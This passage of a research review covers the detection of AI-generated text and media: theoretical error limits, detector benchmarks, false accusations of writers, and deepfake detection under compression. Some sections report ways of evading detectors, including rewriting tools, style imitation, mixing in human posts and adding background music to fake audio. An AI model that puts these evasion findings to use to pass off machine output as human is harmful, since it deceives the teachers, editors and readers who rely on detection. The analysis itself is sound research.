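Consider a student whose writing is within a distance δ of a generator's. A detector that catches a share β of AI essays must also flag that student's own work at least β − δ of the time, because no detector can treat the two distributions more differently than the distance between them allows. If a share π of students are that close, the average false-positive rate is at least

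$$\pi(\beta - \delta).$$

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within 0.05 of the generator and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false-positive rate for those students is then at least 0.80 − 0.05 = 75%, so the average across all students is at least 0.10 × 0.75 = 7.5%. At a university that checks one genuine essay from each of 10,000 students, this minimum amounts to 750 false accusations, all against the 1,000 students whose style resembles the generator's.

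Suppose the university instead promises that no student will face a false-positive rate above 1%. The detector can then catch at most 1% plus the distance between the generator and the student whose writing is closest to it. If that distance is 0.05, it catches at most 6% of AI essays. One such student is enough to impose this limit, so capping the false-positive rate for every student reduces detection much more than capping the average.

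Garland chose these numbers to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured how many students are that close. The Pangram result suggests far fewer than 10%, at least among the writers in that test, because at those error rates at most about one in 190 could have been within 0.05 of the machines. A university with many students writing in a second language could have a higher proportion, and a detector could still flag a few people repeatedly even if its average false-positive rate is low.

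For any group, the average false-positive rate is likewise at least β minus the distance between the group's pooled writing and the generator's. Garland cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors misclassified 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. He considers overlap the theoretical explanation, but poor detectors could also have produced those errors. As he acknowledges, a classifier can prove that two distributions are far apart but not that they are close. He therefore recommends that universities test detectors on essays known to be written by humans, separately for each group of students and type of assignment.

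The distance between student and machine writing depends on the type of assignment. A 500-word summary of a set article leaves both students and machines little freedom, so their texts tend to overlap. Essays on a student's own experience should be easier to tell apart from machine-written ones.

Garland is right that better software cannot overcome the limit for writers whose text overlaps with the generator's. But he goes a little too far in calling the limit independent of AI quality, because the distances depend on the generator as well as the students, and a model with a distinctive style could be far from every student.

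Comparing a new essay with a portfolio of the student's supervised work would help a teacher judge whether it was generated, though the student's style may change over a term. On average, individual students' writing differs from the generator's at least as much as their pooled writing does, because pooling blurs the differences between students.

### What counts as AI-generated

All these calculations also assume that every text is either human or generated. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, find no agreed definition of generated text. One survey they quote includes any natural-language text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Another includes only the output of a neural language model. If a researcher writes a paper and then has software correct the grammar, the paper is machine-generated under the first definition and possibly under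 the second.

If a detector flags that researcher's paper, the flag is correct under a broad definition of AI writing but a false accusation under one based on who did the thinking. Garland concedes that dividing writing into human and AI, as he does, is a simplification and that the problem may be partly ill-posed near the boundary.

The distribution of generated text is no better defined, because a model writes differently for each prompt. Geng and Poibeau argue that researchers usually test detectors on responses to common, direct requests, which are a small part of what models can write. A total variation distance measured on those responses may not apply to text generated for someone who asks for an unusual style or supplies pages of their own writing to imitate.

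Mixing human and machine posts makes an account harder to detect. If a machine writes a share λ of the posts and a person writes the rest, the total variation (TV) distance between the account's posts and ordinary human posts is λ times what it would be if the machine wrote them all. The number of posts needed for the same guarantee then grows by a factor of 1/λ². If the TV distance for fully machine-written posts is 0.1, reliable detection takes 1,000 posts when a machine writes all of them and 100,000 when it writes a tenth. An investigator who knew which posts to examine would need far fewer, but finding them also requires telling machine text from human text.

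The effect of editing is harder to put into a formula because it depends on what the editor changes. Replacing the phrases a model overuses may remove most of the evidence with little work, but an editor who reorganises the argument may leave those phrases in place.

Human language is also changing. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that found traces of language models' vocabulary in people's speech, and they expect the gap between human and machine writing to narrow from both sides, though not to disappear. A false-positive rate measured on passages from before 2020 may therefore understate the rate for people who have since spent years reading chatbot output.

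## Detecting machine-written text

Nobody knows the exact probabilities that an ideal detector would compare, so real detectors estimate the difference between human and machine text indirectly. Some measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Others are classifiers, which learn to tell human text from machine text using many labelled examples.

### Measuring predictability

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "she poured herself a cup of", it might give "tea" a probability of one half and "gravel" one in 100,000. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability, so in base 2 "tea" scores 1 and "gravel" about 17. For a text of *n* words,

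$$\text{average surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is 2 raised to this power. Generators tend to choose words they find likely, so their output usually has lower perplexity than human writing. A detector can simply flag any text whose perplexity falls below a threshold, without learning from labelled examples.

The original GPTZero combined perplexity with burstiness, the amount by which perplexity varies within a text. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the current version still relies on both measures, while Xu and colleagues call it a trained classifier. DetectGPT, a method from 2023, makes small changes to a passage and checks how far they lower its probability. The changes usually make a generator's own text less probable, because the generator had already picked likely words, but their effect on human text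 is less predictable.

Human writing can have low perplexity too. In their *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024), from the company that makes Pangram, point out that perplexity-based detectors mistake the Declaration of Independence for machine-written text. It appears in language models' training data, so they can predict it very well. People who write with a small vocabulary also produce predictable text. Another problem is that calculating perplexity exactly requires the generator's own probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open model but not for most commercial ones, so for those a detector has to use another model's probabilities.

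### Learning from matched pairs

A classifier can easily learn the wrong thing from its examples. If most of the human texts were restaurant reviews and most of the AI texts were essays, it would learn to tell reviews from essays. Emi and Spero avoid this with "mirror prompts". For each human document, they have a language model write another on the same topic and of about the same length. A three-star review of a particular café, for example, is matched with an AI three-star review of the same café, with a similar word count. They also remove giveaways from the AI texts, such as an opening "Sure! Here is an essay".

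They had about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. Generating an AI mirror for each would have cost too much, and adding more random examples stopped helping once accuracy reached about 98%. So they trained a first version on a small part of the collection, ran it on the remaining human documents and picked out some that it wrongly flagged as AI. They added these to the training set, each with a new AI mirror, and retrained the classifier. They repeated this until the classifier stopped improving.

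This procedure focuses on the human writing that looks most like a machine's, which is the writing that leads to false accusations. On about four million human documents held back from training, it cut the false-positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02%. Those documents came from the same collections as the training set, so the rate could be higher on unfamiliar kinds of writing. Emi and Spero tried to check this by leaving email out of the training, but report the resulting false-positive rate as 0.8% in one place and zero in another.

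Earlier detectors were much worse. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the company's detector caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If one text in ten had been AI-written, only about a quarter of its flags would have been right. OpenAI withdrew the detector within six months because of its low accuracy. The study by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors misclassified most of the English-test essays by non-native speakers, is also from 2023.

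Later tests suggest that the false positives came mostly from flaws in those detectors, rather than from the overlap in writing styles that Garland proposes. Emi and Spero kept the study's 91 essays out of Pangram's training data, and Pangram flagged none of them. It could not have done this and still caught nearly all AI text if learners' essays and machine text were almost indistinguishable. Ninety-one essays are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 2% or 3%, but Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and only 0.09% of 5,600 by undergraduates in Asia. These are the company's own tests, and an independent test on learners' writing is still needed.

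### Six genres and four generators

Jabarian and Imas ran the most detailed independent comparison. Their 1,992 human passages were 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. The four generators were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The published prompt gave a topic and a word count and asked for clear, human-like writing.

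In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flagged. The second is the share of passages it missed from whichever AI generator was hardest to catch.

| Genre | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% / 0% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 0.5% / 3.2% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
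| News | 460 | 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 1.7% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 4.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 7.0% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.7% / 1.6% | 2.4% / 5.0% |

The fourth detector, an open-source RoBERTa model trained on the output of GPT-2, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. Free detectors of that age make the whole field look much worse than it is.

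The results for the commercial detectors are slightly inflated because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, and no institution could have known those values in advance. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all passages, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the generator. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

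Half the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some with punctuation so old-fashioned that an excerpt contained no full stop. Distinguishing these passages from a 2025 chatbot's prose is probably easier than most real detection tasks. The six genres did not include student essays or scientific papers.

Capping false positives first, as Jabarian and Imas recommend, changes the comparison. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35% of any generator's passages, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero gave 14 human passages, or 0.7%, a score above 0.9, and it flagged the same number of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed between 0.2% and 2.9%. An institution that compared the detectors at only one cap could therefore reject a fairly good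 detector over four or five human passages.

Very short texts are harder to classify. Jabarian and Imas tested about 160 passages of under 50 words from each source, and Originality.ai returned no score for some of them. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI reviews and blog posts, and Pangram up to 7%. For news, GPTZero missed as many as 44% and Pangram 22%, but those rates seem to come from only nine news passages per generator.

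StealthGPT was the rewriting tool that defeated GPTZero in the tests. Depending on the genre and generator, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten passages, and Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%. Pangram missed at most 5%, and none of the rewritten novels or résumés. StealthGPT also damaged some texts. It muddled one article about a failed bill in the North Dakota senate and blamed "a recent court loss" that wasn't in the original. Someone who wants a rewritten essay to get past both a detector and a teacher may need to repair it by hand.

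### Imitating a particular author

In 2026, Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available that June on text from newer generators. The test included 495 human passages of about 500 words each, all written before ChatGPT's release by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five real passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on that subject from a plain prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted texts.

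| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plainly prompted AI texts missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

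The plain-prompt results are remarkable because these generators were far more capable than those of 2023. But the imitations required no special software or knowledge of how detectors work. Epoch AI made them by pasting in five blog posts, and a student could just as easily paste in five old essays.

More than half of Pangram's misses were scientific passages by Gemini, of which it missed 16 out of 33. Scientific prose follows strict conventions, so a scientist's style may differ less from a machine's, though the test can't confirm this. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "Mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because the machine had written the whole passage. Counting "Mixed" verdicts as catches would lower the miss rates for imitations to 6% and 9%.

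Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human texts as AI-written. Sixteen of these were fiction, which was about one in ten of the human stories. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* mentions an earlier Authors Guild test in which both Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human texts. A different version of the detector or a different choice of stories could explain the discrepancy.

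### Why detection improved while generators did too

Better training methods explain part of the improvement, but a classifier can only learn differences that exist between human and machine text. The leading explanation for why those differences persist is post-training, which gives assistants a style that Anand and colleagues describe as polished, hedged, affirming and very regular in structure. That style would explain why detectors in their experiments flagged text from post-trained models much more often than text from base models. A generator can therefore become much better at reasoning and still write in a style that detectors can recognize.

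The hypothesis would also explain the imitation results. Xu and colleagues found that a model's continuation of a human-written sentence looked slightly more human to detectors than its continuation of an AI-written one. Five passages by a real author give the model much more human text to follow, and could pull it further from its usual style. Still, post-training is probably not the only thing that makes detection possible, since the detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* recognised base-model text too.

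Commercial writing provides some of the best evidence that AI style involves more than favourite words. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 versions written by five models. Madler, who works at the company Sitefire, had a language model answer 176 questions about each post's structure, such as what evidence it used and in what order it made its points. A classifier using only those answers scored 97.0 out of 100 on macro-F1, which measures accuracy on both kinds of text. The score was still 96.1 after each model had reworded its own posts.

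The five models came from different companies, but their posts shared the same few structures, while the human posts had rarer ones. We would expect this if developers all train their assistants to please similar raters, but Madler used no base models, so the result doesn't test that cause directly. Reorganising the argument or prompting for an unusual structure might defeat the method more easily than rewording did.

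Stylistic habits common in AI writing are visible on the open web even without a detector. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted stylistic features in English pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes and a group of words including "delve" and "testament" each became about twice as frequent, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. Some of the increase could come from people picking up habits from chatbots, but it is very fast for ordinary drift in human writing.

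Researchers ran 490,000 web pages through Open Pangram, a freely available version of the Pangram detector. In the July 2026 sample, it flagged 10% of all pages and over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. In January 2021, when hardly any pages could have been AI-written, it flagged about 1.1% of .com pages and 0.6% of .edu pages. By early 2026, it flagged 9.4% and 1.0%. If the false-positive rates stayed the same, roughly one in nine of the early 2026 flags on .com pages were false alarms, as were more than half of those on .edu pages.

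*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for such errors and still estimates a much higher total, with about 24% of web pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Unlike the Pew study, it covers all languages, leaves out pages with very little text and allows for the AI pages that detectors miss. Detectors can miss many of these pages outside English. In the paper's test of other languages, Binoculars, a perplexity-based method, caught only 15% of the machine text.

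### Rewritten abstracts, newer models and mixed authorship

In the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI, either a person or a machine wrote all of each original passage. Much real use involves both. A researcher may write an abstract and ask a model to improve it, or write in Japanese and have a model translate it.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, came closer to this situation. They had 23 model versions reduce human-written *PNAS* abstracts to lists of key points, then rewrite the lists as prose. They then ran Pangram on 400 rewritten abstracts per model and 5,000 untouched human ones.

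Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000, or 0.02%, the same rate its makers had reported two years earlier. But it judged many of the rewritten abstracts to be fully human-written, from 6.5% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5 to 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a recent open model from Meta. Disagreement over what counts as AI-generated does not explain these misses, because Nakajima and Mizuno also counted Pangram's label for AI-assisted text as a correct detection. The miss rate also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. Four free detectors did worse, missing more than two-thirds of the abstracts from every model.

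Nakajima and Mizuno found no significant relation between a model's release date and Pangram's miss rate across versions dated from June 2023 to August 2026. This fits the post-training explanation fairly well, since an assistant's style depends on its developer's choices and need not become more human with each release. It also means that a detector's success on one generator is weak evidence that it will catch the next. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that Pangram classified 66% of abstracts by GPT-5.4 as human until the company updated the detector.

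*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns that a detector's percentage does not establish how much of a mixed text a machine wrote. It also notes that, according to Pangram's documentation for version 4.1, the detector cannot judge AI translations or reference lists. An editor therefore cannot rely on it to check an AI-translated manuscript or its bibliography.

### False accusations

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.02% would still wrongly flag about 200 of every million human-written texts, and each writer affected may have no way to prove they wrote the text. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, who sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote it all herself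 and told the client so, but she didn't pursue the matter because the job was minor.

In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes a case that others could partly check. A reader accused him of using AI in an old post and pointed to a section of about 300 words. Pangram classified that section as 100% AI-written but the whole essay, about 5,000 words, as 100% human, both with high confidence. It also classified the disputed section as human when deBoer split it into smaller pieces.

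Outsiders can't verify that deBoer wrote the section, but the verdicts contradict one another either way. His accuser had also singled out one part of a long essay. Anyone who tests enough of a writer's passages will eventually find one that the detector flags, even if its error rate per passage is tiny. Running several detectors and acting on a flag from any of them has the same effect. Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of human abstracts, and together the detectors wrongly flagged 12%.

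Institutions already act on these scores. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to screen submissions to its position-paper track and rejected 178, or 18%, without review. Pangram probably flagged no honest author's paper if it is as accurate on position papers as on *PNAS* abstracts, but it could have flagged nine or ten if its false-positive rate on them is 1%. The screening would also have been uneven, since it would have missed some authors who used AI because of the model they chose.

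Emi and Spero strongly discourage using their own detector as the sole judge of academic misconduct. Garland, who is much more critical of detectors, also argues that a score should never be the only evidence. Accused writers can offer drafts, notes or a document's editing history if they kept them. McGraw has since changed how she writes, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that other authors are changing their writing because of the detector.

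## Detecting synthetic images, audio and video

Detectors of synthetic images, audio and video have done much worse in independent tests than the best text detectors, even though media files can give a detector far more to examine. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains more than three million colour values, while an essay may have only a few hundred words. The traces that image, audio and video detectors rely on differ from one generator to the next, and ordinary file sharing often destroys them.

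### Traces in the file and in the scene

Many image generators create a picture in compressed form and then enlarge it. Enlarging it involves calculating neighbouring pixels from the same few numbers, which leaves faint, regular patterns. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different widths and directions, reveals these patterns as unusual strength or weakness at certain frequencies.

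*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports signs that BitMind's image detector depends on generators enlarging a compressed version of the image. Both authors work for BitMind, which sells detection. In their tests on 21 generators, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.999 for 18 of them but only 0.856 for Hourglass, which skips that step and produces pixels directly. The missing step may not be the whole explanation, because the detector had no trouble with Imagen 3, which descends from generators that also work directly in pixels.

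Other detectors reconstruct the image with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into a picture step by step. They add noise to the image, have the model remove it, and compare the result with the original. A picture from a similar model usually comes back almost unchanged, while a photograph comes back with more errors. The method works best when the reconstructing model resembles the one that made the fake. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that DistilDIRE, a detector built on this idea, had an AUROC of 0.99 on images from early diffusion models but 0.52 on fakes that circulated in 2024.

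An analyst can also check whether the scene is physically possible. Parallel edges that recede from the camera should appear to meet at a single point, and lines drawn from the tips of shadows through the objects that cast them should lead back to the light. In video, the lips should close when the speaker makes a "p" or "b" sound. Chandra and colleagues used the match between mouth and voice as a main test when labelling recordings. Lip-sync software is designed to make the mouth match new words, so the test catches only software that does this badly. The labellers also sometimes confused manipulated videos with honestly dubbed ones.

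### What sharing does to the traces

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely notice, and many of the frequency patterns are in that detail. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts or erases the patterns. Photographing a screen does the most damage, because it replaces the file's pixels with new ones that carry a real camera's noise. All three also interfere with reconstruction, because they give a fake features that the generator would not have produced.

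Shadows and vanishing points survive compression much better, because it does not move them. Lip movements should also survive moderate compression, but a small, blurred mouth is hard to read, and careless re-recording can put a genuine video's sound out of sync with its picture.

JPEG compression and resizing affect detectors differently. On face-swapped images, BitMind's detector had an AUROC of 0.936 with the original files, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after the images were shrunk to 128 pixels. SBI, an older detector, fell from 0.857 to 0.361 after shrinking, which is worse than guessing. But another detector, MAT, improved from 0.800 to 0.892 after JPEG compression, so it presumably relied on different traces.

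*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for re-recording. Ten image detectors averaged 85% balanced accuracy on a standard collection and 71% on one that included screenshots, photographs of screens and images sent through social platforms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine images accepted, so guessing scores 50%. The two collections contain different pictures, so re-recording may not account for the whole gap.

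Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. In GenImage, a popular test collection, the photographs and the fakes had been compressed differently, so a detector could score well by recognising how a file had been compressed instead of recognising the generator. Researchers now often compress the fakes to match the photographs, as in *Where Detectors Fail* (2026).

### From a contest to fakes in circulation

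In 2020 Facebook and several partners held the Deepfake Detection Challenge, with a million dollars in prizes and more than 100,000 videos of paid actors for training. According to Facebook's published results, the best entry on the public test set classified about 83% of the videos correctly. On a hidden set that included unfamiliar material, the highest accuracy of any entry was 65%.

Detectors have since become good at identifying fakes of that generation. After BitMind removed clips that closely resembled its specialist face detector's training data, the detector had an AUROC of 0.947 on about 1,000 videos from the contest's dataset, but by then people were sharing different kinds of fakes.

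Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service that let journalists, and later the public, check whether media was fake. The material covered 52 languages and 88 websites. Users often submitted items they could not judge, so both the fakes and the genuine items were probably harder than average to classify.

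Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested three open-source detectors for each medium and reported that AUROC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with earlier tests. A detector whose AUROC falls from nearly 1 to little more than 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, has lost almost all its ability to tell fake from real. The video detectors' individual scores imply a fall of about 41% rather than 50%, but that hardly changes the conclusion.

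| Medium | Best open-source detector, earlier tests | Same detector, 2024 material | Best open-source detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues obtained the retrained scores by training the detectors on 60% of the new material and testing them on the rest. Retraining helped greatly with video and audio, so the newer fakes still contained usable traces, but the detectors had originally learned to rely on different ones.

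The commercial audio score is probably too high, because commercial detectors helped determine some of the labels. When the labellers could not trace a recording's source, they called it fake only if it sounded implausible and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Anyone could also make fake audio harder to detect by adding background music. Even after retraining, the audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes.

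### New image generators

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *AIGI-26* that images from the newest generators still contain traces. They assembled 126,600 images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, along with an equal number of photographs of similar subjects, and tested 15 detectors as their developers had released them. Most classified about half the images correctly, and three caught no more than 0.2% of the fakes.

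Ding and colleagues then retrained the detectors, along with one they had not tested before and one of their own, MAFDNet, on 5% of the collection. They tested the retrained detectors on the other 95% and on two other recent collections. The results for four of them show that retraining helped, but that the improvement carried over poorly to the other two collections.

| Detector | AIGI-26, as released | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench, retrained on AIGI-26 | Treasure-37, retrained on AIGI-26 |
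|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNND (2020) | 52.8% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 68.0% |
| AIDE (2025) | 49.7% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| LTD (2026) | 50.0% | 87.1% | 51.9% | 66.3% |
| MAFDNet (2026) | – | 88.5% | 69.8% | 68.3% |

After retraining, CNND, a detector designed in 2020, came close to the newest detectors and did better than AIDE and LTD on both outside collections. Recent training examples seem to matter more than a detector's design.

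MAFDNet's error rates imply a total variation distance of at least 0.77 between the fakes and the photographs in AIGI-26, so these generators are still far from making detection impossible. But some of that distance may have nothing to do with AI, because the photographs came from a single web collection and a detector can learn the quirks of that source. This would also help explain why accuracy fell to about 70% elsewhere.

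MAFDNet also wrongly flagged about 10% of the photographs as AI-made, even after retraining. If 1% of the images on a website were AI-made, only about 8% of the images MAFDNet flagged would be AI-made.

### Nearly perfect detectors in an unwinnable race

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, studied which kinds of fake image are easiest to detect. They trained a separate diffusion model to imitate each of 19 image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of food. They then trained six detectors to tell each model's output from the real images. They measured each dataset's complexity by how far PNG compression could shrink it.

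Fakes were easiest to detect in datasets of intermediate complexity. The six detectors' average accuracy was 76% to 82% on the four simplest datasets and 80% to 91% on the eight most complex, but about 98% on several in between. Aczel and colleagues explain that a generator can learn simple images almost perfectly, while its mistakes in very varied images are hard to tell from genuine variety. Resolution also affected accuracy. When medical scans were tested at 32, 64 and 128 pixels across, all the detectors were very accurate at 128 because the generator could not reproduce the fine detail correctly.

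However, the drop at high complexity came mostly from the weaker detectors. The largest detector, an image-recognition network with 11 million parameters, exceeded 99% accuracy on 14 of the 19 datasets when the researchers retrained all of it. Its lowest score was 93.8%, for handwritten Japanese characters, and it was essentially perfect on anime faces, the most complex dataset.

This result is compatible with the paper's title, which refers to the proof that no detector can beat guessing once a generator matches the real distribution exactly. The generators in the experiment were nowhere near doing so, since an accuracy of 99.9% on equal numbers of real and fake images requires a total variation distance of at least 0.998 between the real and generated distributions. Aczel and colleagues expect generators to close the gap eventually, but they studied one type of generator at one moment,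 so their results cannot show how fast the gap is closing, if at all.

The small scale of the tests makes it hard to tell whether detectors would do better or worse on real fakes. The main tests used images of 32 by 32 pixels from generators much weaker than commercial ones. But the detectors also had an unusual advantage, because they trained on thousands of images from the same generator they were tested on, and nobody had compressed or edited the test images. A newsroom checking a picture from social media usually doesn't know which generator to train a detector on.

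### Fakes that people shared as evidence

WildAIGC-Bench tests detectors on images closer to those newsrooms have to check. Yu and colleagues used news reports and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, the ten specialised image detectors caught 28% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. One detector that the researchers had trained themselves averaged 95% on eight earlier collections but scored 61% on this one.

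General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, averaging 73%. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash led with 79%, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagging only 1.6% of the real photographs. These models can use knowledge of the world as well as traces in the pixels. Kimi-K3, for instance, flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly because the sign had survived the wildfire.

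That knowledge makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model may have seen a famous fake, or an article debunking it, during training and would then do worse on a new one. The general-purpose models also relied on captions and visible logos. When Yu and colleagues cropped 126 of the fakes to remove the surrounding post, these models' detection rate fell by about 13 percentage points, while the specialised detectors' rate rose by 5.

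Small edits were the hardest to catch. In one case, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors and models in the study both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. For 17 of 20 such pairs, most of the detectors and models accepted both pictures. A small edit leaves most of the pixels unchanged, so evidence averaged over the whole image suggests that the picture is authentic.

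Detection rates have also fallen over time. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six detectors and general-purpose models on 10,866 AI-generated images that circulated from 2023 to 2025. All of them caught a smaller share of the newer fakes, but their false-positive rates stayed fairly steady. Someone who monitored only complaints about false accusations would not have noticed the decline.

Sharing can harm video detection even more. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used nine generators to turn still images into videos of crises. General-purpose models specially trained to detect AI video flagged 46.0% of the fakes at first, but only 1.4% after simulated sharing on social media. Conventional detectors got only slightly worse because their results were already close to chance.

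### What people can see

Untrained people are not much better than chance at telling synthetic images from real ones. Aczel and colleagues cite experiments in which people classified images correctly about 62% of the time. Training helps a little. In a 2022 experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, people classified 48% of real and synthetic faces correctly. A separate group got 59% right after a short lesson on common flaws, with feedback after every answer. The lesson covered the flaws of only one generator, so people who rely on it, like automated detectors, may do worse when a new generator appears.

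Specialists with enough time do better. When Chandra and colleagues had their lead labeller recheck a tenth of the collection, the new labels differed from the originals in 7% to 9% of cases, depending on the medium. They infer that human analysts are at least 90% accurate and that no commercial detector they tested reached this standard. This inference is weak, because two people can agree on a wrong answer. The analysts also searched for original sources, read fact-checkers' reports and set aside cases they could not settle, whereas the detectors had only the file. The comparison is therefore better evidence that investigation helps than that people can spot fakes by eye.

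Farid, who teaches at Berkeley and has spent years authenticating media for governments and journalists, has become much more pessimistic. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises a June *New York Times* profile in which he described failing his own tests and said, "I feel like I'm going blind." In July, Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported his view that fakes now get past tools he created.

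Farid told a class that he was still confident in his forensic abilities, but that each investigation takes time, while the average social media post gets half its attention in under 90 seconds. His complaint is therefore partly about speed, which matters less in a court case than in breaking news.

Farid also estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This is one expert's estimate, and "fake" may cover more than AI output. If half of all images were AI-made, about 89% of MAFDNet's flags would be correct instead of 8%.

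### Where detectors hold up

The strongest results come mostly from commercial detectors. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested several on political deepfakes, and the best, Incode's, was 91% accurate with a false-positive rate of 2.6%. *VendorBench-100* (2026) found that commercial detectors typically outperformed free ones and general-purpose AI models on images, though the collection was small. Some commercial tools reject files that do not meet their requirements, so accuracy on the files they accept can overstate the tools' usefulness.

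Chandra and colleagues suspect that commercial detectors owe their advantage mainly to better training data. BitMind bases its system on collecting such data. It pays outside participants to produce fakes that fool current detectors, then trains new versions on them. On a fixed set of images from recent generators, AUROC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. For video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936. The newer versions had trained on other output from the same generators, so these gains show the value of catching up through retraining and are not evidence that the system can anticipate new fakes.

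A better test of how the detector handles future fakes used ones that participants produced more than two months after the April version was finished. The detector caught 92% of about 16,000 images and 80% of about 17,000 videos, with no clear decline over three weeks. That is encouraging, but three weeks is a short time, and the test could not measure false positives because it contained no genuine images or videos.

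Miyachi and Uys report how BitMind's detector performs when false positives must be rare, which is unusual for a company testing its own product. On material from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, the detector's AUROC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, at least as good as the best commercial results from the original study. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos.

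## How generators and detectors adapt to each other

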